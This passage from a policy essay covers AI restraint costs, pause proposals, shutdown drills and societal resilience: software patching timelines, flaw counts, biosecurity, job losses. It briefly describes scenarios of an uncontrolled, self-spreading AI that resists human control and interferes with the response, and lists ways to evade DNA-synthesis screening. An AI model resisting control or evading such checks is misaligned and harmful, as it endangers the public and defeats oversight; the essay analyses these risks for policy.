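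These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some trends could move in the opposite direction. Better chip monitoring would make restraint easier, and Barnett accepts that job losses and misuse could weaken public support for AI. The premise is still strong for algorithmic progress and copied weights, because a government can't make people forget a training method or retrieve every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

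Barnett adds that nobody will know in advance when the last chance to act has passed, so governments should act early. On its own, people could have used this argument to justify almost any restriction in 2020, and could still use it in 2030 even if the last chance had passed by then. The case for acting early therefore depends on whether the measures really impose little burden.

Chip records, tests of AI capabilities and research on monitoring cost little compared with a frontier data centre. If they cost $300 million a year for ten years, the total is $3 billion. If there is a 1% chance that governments will need them to prevent $1 trillion in damage, and they work half the time, the expected benefit is $5 billion. At a 0.2% chance, the expected benefit is $1 billion, which is less than the cost. Nobody can estimate that probability reliably, so the best measures to start with are those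 that are useful anyway, such as chip records that also help catch smugglers.

Barnett's other proposals have greater drawbacks. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting from cloud companies, which could prevent a university from owning its own cluster. He would also make new chips stop working unless they securely report their location, so a fault in the location system could shut down a hospital's computers.

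These powers could also be abused. Barnett notes that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that builds this infrastructure as a precaution therefore gives its successors a way to reward allies and punish critics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order against Anthropic, a company his department was already in dispute with. Congress could reduce the danger by giving one body the monitoring data and another the power to ask a court for an order.

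A strong objection to a long American halt is that Chinese developers could catch up or overtake. Barnett agrees that sustained restraint would need international verification. He points to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. However, chips are harder to count than missiles, and secret sites would remain a problem. Competition with China is a much weaker objection to keeping records and developing monitoring tools, because neither slows American companies much.

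### Proposals to pace the whole field

Calls for a slowdown predate these bills. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. In 2026 people inside the companies also called for a slowdown, in an employees' letter in July and in Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier.

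A pause of fixed length is simple to announce, but developers can work around it. During a six-month pause on large training runs, a company could improve its algorithms and install more chips, then train a bigger model than it had planned. A cap on the growth of training compute has a similar weakness. If each year the cap let compute double and better algorithms tripled its efficiency, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year.

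Pacing could instead depend on evidence, with each large step waiting until evaluators judge the safeguards adequate. This would tie the delay to the danger, but it needs better safety tests than those available. It would also give evaluators considerable power over when a company could earn money from its next model.

Companies can't easily organise a slowdown themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down their products could break competition law, and each company would suspect the others of cheating. Congress could allow narrow safety agreements under government supervision, with the workload checks described earlier used to detect violations.

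Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told Canadian legislators that building an "off-switch" would mean having the technical, institutional and legal capability to stop, not shutting down all AI development. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that the political will for an agreement to stop advancing the frontier did not yet exist.

### Practising a shutdown

A legal order to halt a model achieves little if nobody can carry it out. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones within 90 minutes, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off everyone. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to prepare for a shutdown, but an opinion piece in CyberScoop expresses doubt that this would solve the problem of unpredictable agents. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch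 would itself cause disaster. An attacker could realistically seize the controls and turn off a model that hospitals or cyber defenders rely on. Developers could make this harder by requiring several people to approve a shutdown. The switch also could not stop stolen weights from running on someone else's computers.

RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a worse emergency in its "Robot Insurgency" exercise. Participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a major cyberattack without at first knowing whether a foreign state or an uncontrolled AI system was behind it. An order to an AI company would not stop an attack by a foreign state, and retaliating against a state for something an AI system had done could start a war. Officials would therefore need specialists who could trace the attack quickly, and a way to ask other governments what they knew.

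Another RAND report, which Barnett cites, examines last resorts against an AI system that spreads by itself. They include shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Barnett thinks even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded. These measures would also cripple the power grids and hospitals that the government was trying to protect.

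The US has begun more modest preparations. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first exercise on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies in June 2024, and published a voluntary guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. The guide doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model.

Exercises should also test the practical steps of a shutdown. Officials could ask a developer, without warning, to cut off one group of test accounts, stop the agents on one internal project and preserve their logs. The officials would time each step. Such a drill in May 2026 could have revealed that Anthropic was unable to sort users by nationality, and Commerce could have asked for a fix before it needed users sorted that way.

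## Making society better able to withstand harm from AI

A shutdown order can't disable copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Once an ability has spread that far, a government can only limit the damage people do with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them, such as compute thresholds, pre-release tests and emergency orders, from adaptation, which takes the spread of AI as given and changes the rest of society. Examples of adaptation include backup generators, staff training and vaccine stockpiles.

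### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In this account, harm from AI develops in five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can prevent the use, the first harm or the wider effects.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords, then sells the stolen designs to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff names and addresses off the internet, and the police can deter others by prosecuting offenders. If the emails still arrive, the company can defend itself by training staff to recognise them, using software to flag suspicious messages, and requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. Remedies can limit the harm if the thief still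 gets in. The company can plant false designs among the real ones, and the government can discourage engineers from working for the buyer, which may need their expertise to understand the documents.

The three steps multiply:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

With 200 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. Halving all three factors would cut it to $2.5 million. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because deterrence tends to put off the clumsiest attackers, whose emails would have failed anyway.

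These steps don't depend on knowing which model the criminal used, an advantage that grows as models get cheaper to build. Adaptation also doesn't restrict legitimate users, whereas a filter that blocks questions about viruses hinders students and vaccine researchers. The drawback is that thousands of companies have to train their own staff, whereas a single developer can install a filter.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. For example, a health ministry is resilient if it can notice a new kind of attack and get every hospital to respond within a week, whereas a hospital with good backups has adapted only to today's ransomware.

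### How long defenders have

Society's time to adapt to a new AI ability is the delay between the ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Fist and colleagues use a lag of about eight months for Chinese and open models, and concluded in August that Chinese organisations would probably have the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the end of 2026. Anthropic estimated in June that such models could become more common within 6 to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

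These estimates differ largely because they compare different models on different tasks. A developer can also train its model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and so match a rival's score before matching the rival's ability on unfamiliar problems. Benchmark scores may therefore understate the delay. Four months is still the safer figure for planning, because a hospital loses little by updating its software too early.

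The difference between four and eight months matters a great deal for software flaws. The table assumes that someone reports a flaw on the day the frontier model appears, that the software's maker uses all the time it has to write a fix, and that users then update half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days.

| Delay before open models catch up | Systems still vulnerable if the fix takes 90 days | If the fix takes 30 days |
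|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, and the low end of UK AISI's range) | 48% | 12% |
| 7 months (the high end of UK AISI's range) | 6% | 1.5% |
| 8 months (Fist and colleagues) | 3% | 0.7% |

For years, researchers who find a software flaw have usually given its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish it. Anthropic will cut this to 30 days for serious flaws it reports from January 2027, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026)). A deadline puts pressure on the maker but doesn't help it write the fix. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

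In four months, an organisation can install existing fixes, require a second step at login and disconnect old machines. In seven or eight, it could also replace some of those machines and test its recovery plans. Even eight months is too short to rewrite a large body of code or build a vaccine factory, so those projects have to start before the dangerous ability appears.

Governments can also try to lengthen the delay before open models catch up. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months to the American lead. But attackers don't need to wait for open models if someone steals a closed model's weights or gets around its safeguards.

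### Finding and fixing flaws in software

The largest public test of AI-assisted defence is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos Preview and its successors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Claude model.

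Results were much weaker for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Checking and fixing flaws has replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

Later counts seem to conflict. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that this figure comes from only 33 organisations, and reports more than 9,300 patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers open-source software. Anthropic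 was reporting 629 by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' findings and Anthropic's own scans, to October | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| All open-source findings, checked or not, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Open-source flaws marked as reported to maintainers, 2 November | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
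| Open-source flaws, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The 0.6% figure is the least fair to Anthropic, because it counts flaws that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix. Outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026)). The rise from 217 to 629 probably doesn't reflect a burst of repairs, since Anthropic's two tallies already disagreed in September, when its dashboard showed 421 fixes and its ledger 202 (Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026)). But even a 12% fix rate leaves most of the reported flaws open.

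Maintainers also judged many of the findings to be less serious than Claude did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers called 51.3% critical or high. Anthropic has since started sending reports that no person has checked to some projects. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 such reports by early November. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity.

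VulnCheck adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic. Most of them may be of little use to an attacker, or attackers may not yet have a model good enough to find and exploit them. In the second case, the number exploited will rise as open models catch up.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is similar and offers vetted defenders models with looser cyber safeguards. To judge either programme, a government would need the same figures from both companies: confirmed flaws, reports sent, fixes released, and fixes installed by users. The last figure is the hardest to collect and the most important, because a fix protects only the users who install it.

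Defenders have an advantage over attackers because the people who wrote a program usually know the rules it is supposed to follow, while an attacker has to guess them. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks one of its own rules. Mythos 5 found 11 of them with only the source code, and 20 when researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026)). Stronger models are narrowing this gap, since Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the code alone. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none.

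Fist and colleagues want a three-year national effort, Operation Patchlight, that would provide defenders of critical infrastructure with AI tools and free computing power to fix open-source code. After Glasswing, such a programme should spend much of its money on people. Paying 500 maintainers $150,000 each would cost $75 million a year, less than the budget Fist and colleagues propose for CAISI.

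Their other large proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source code into the programming language Rust before 2030. Older languages such as C let a program read or write beyond the memory set aside for it, which attackers can use to take control. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced about 70% of their serious flaws to memory errors, so the translation could prevent many such flaws. Rust doesn't prevent logic bugs, though, and Anthropic's researchers found undisclosed ones in the Rust compiler. Translation can also introduce mistakes, so engineers would have to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

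### Preparing for engineered diseases

Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people in clinics. Fist and colleagues argue that AI can supply the information and practical skill that biological attackers mainly lack, but not the manufacturing capacity and equipment that defenders mainly lack.

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared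 with five of the 76 without it.

The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. So few people succeeded that a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result also may not apply to trained biologists or to the stronger models released since. Repeating the trial every year with current models would cost far less than the defences that depend on its results.

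DNA-synthesis screening is an avoidance measure. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many companies do this voluntarily. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation amendment, which Fist and colleagues support, would require it in the United States. Customers can evade screening by splitting an order between companies, buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA, or redesigning a gene so that it no longer resembles the original. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned toxins could evade screening software, then helped its makers improve it. A mandatory standard would therefore need regular testing and a way for companies to recognise split orders.

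Early detection limits how far a disease spreads before anyone responds. An ordinary test detects one particular pathogen, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a new one. Fist and colleagues want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on adding it to existing checks of travellers, wastewater and patients. If infections doubled every four days, an alarm raised two weeks sooner would come when there were about one-eleventh as many infections. If a pandemic that would cost the United States $1 trillion has a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the system would pay for itself by preventing 0.8% of that loss. It would also detect natural outbreaks, so it would be useful even if AI didn't make attacks more likely.

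Stockpiles protect people while scientists work on a vaccine. Reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion at $30 each, about the same as giving each worker a $1 disposable mask every day for a month. The respirators work against any airborne disease, but they need replacement filters and a plan for getting them to people within days. Fist and colleagues would also pay to keep factories ready to produce treatments, commit in advance to buying antivirals that work against many viruses, and fund large trials of ultraviolet light and other ways of cleaning indoor air. Idle factories are the hardest of these to sustain because they look more wasteful with each year that passes without a pandemic.

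### Preparing for job losses

AI could also do great economic harm without any attack or malfunction. The evidence so far suggests a problem for some young workers, but not yet a general loss of jobs. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a relative figure. If the exposed group shrank from 100 jobs to 90 while a comparison group grew from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19%, although only ten jobs had gone. Higher interest rates and a correction after years of heavy hiring in technology could explain part of the gap the study found.

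Productivity research suggests one reason for the limited effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. If testing, approval and sales still take human time, companies have less reason to cut staff than they would if releases had risen as much as coding.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report quarterly to the Labor Department on jobs they cut, filled or left unfilled because of AI. New York added a box about automation to the form employers use to give notice of mass layoffs. By early 2026 no company had ticked it, according to Bloomberg. A company may not know whether AI, weak sales or a new manager caused a layoff, and blaming AI may hurt its reputation.

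Layoff reports can miss the main effect of AI on jobs. If a company with 100 junior staff normally replaces the 20 who leave each year, and AI lets it stop, it will have 80 after a year without laying anyone off. The Hawley–Warner bill is stronger on this point because it covers unfilled jobs. Better routine data would help more than asking employers why their staffing changed. American employers already report each worker's wages to the state for unemployment insurance, but most states don't collect the worker's occupation. Adding it would let economists compare hiring in jobs that are and aren't exposed to AI within months, without relying on employers' explanations. Small employers would face some extra paperwork.

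Warner has also proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. According to Crowell & Moring, the fund would draw on revenue from the depreciation of AI data centres. If so, a slump in data-centre construction could shrink the fund just as workers needed it. Warner and Senator Mike Rounds also back a separate bill for a commission on the future economy, which could study the options but not pay for retraining or other support.

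Help for people who lose their jobs to AI should not depend on proving that AI was the cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an older American programme, helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but only after the Labor Department found that trade was responsible. Proving that AI caused a job loss would be even harder. A fund could instead pay anyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment has fallen by a set amount, whatever the cause. This would cover some people whom AI hadn't affected, but workers would get help while they were still looking for work.

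### Should resilience come before limits?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for putting resilience first in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before it has much effect. They also argue that safety depends on how people use a model. A model that helps write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the better defences are in email systems and banks. They think trying to stop AI from spreading would require ever tighter control over developers, concentrate power in a few companies, and fail as soon as one capable model leaked.

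The findings on coding and software releases support their account of slow adoption. Attackers can move faster, however, because criminals don't have to go through procurement or keep patients safe during an upgrade. Their point about leaks is strong, and falling training costs make it stronger. A limit therefore can't be the only protection, but one that lasts eight months can still help if defenders use that time to prepare.

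Critics reply that some harms happen too fast for any defence. In 2020 the first authorised vaccine against the new coronavirus came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. A government can compensate a company for stolen files and restore a hospital's records from a backup, but it cannot bring back people who died before the vaccine arrived. Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation but accept that it could come too late where damage is permanent. An AI system that resisted human control could be worse, because it might also interfere with the response.

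So the right order depends on the danger. Victims of most cyberattacks can recover and defenders can learn from the attacks, which favours resilience. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government might not have restricted Claude Fable after its release if software had been highly secure at the start of 2026. For engineered pandemics, limits on the most dangerous kinds of help from AI are justified until defences are in place. A legislature could set conditions for relaxing a limit, such as universal DNA screening, a working early-warning network and enough respirators for essential workers. AI companies would then have a commercial reason to lobby for those defences.
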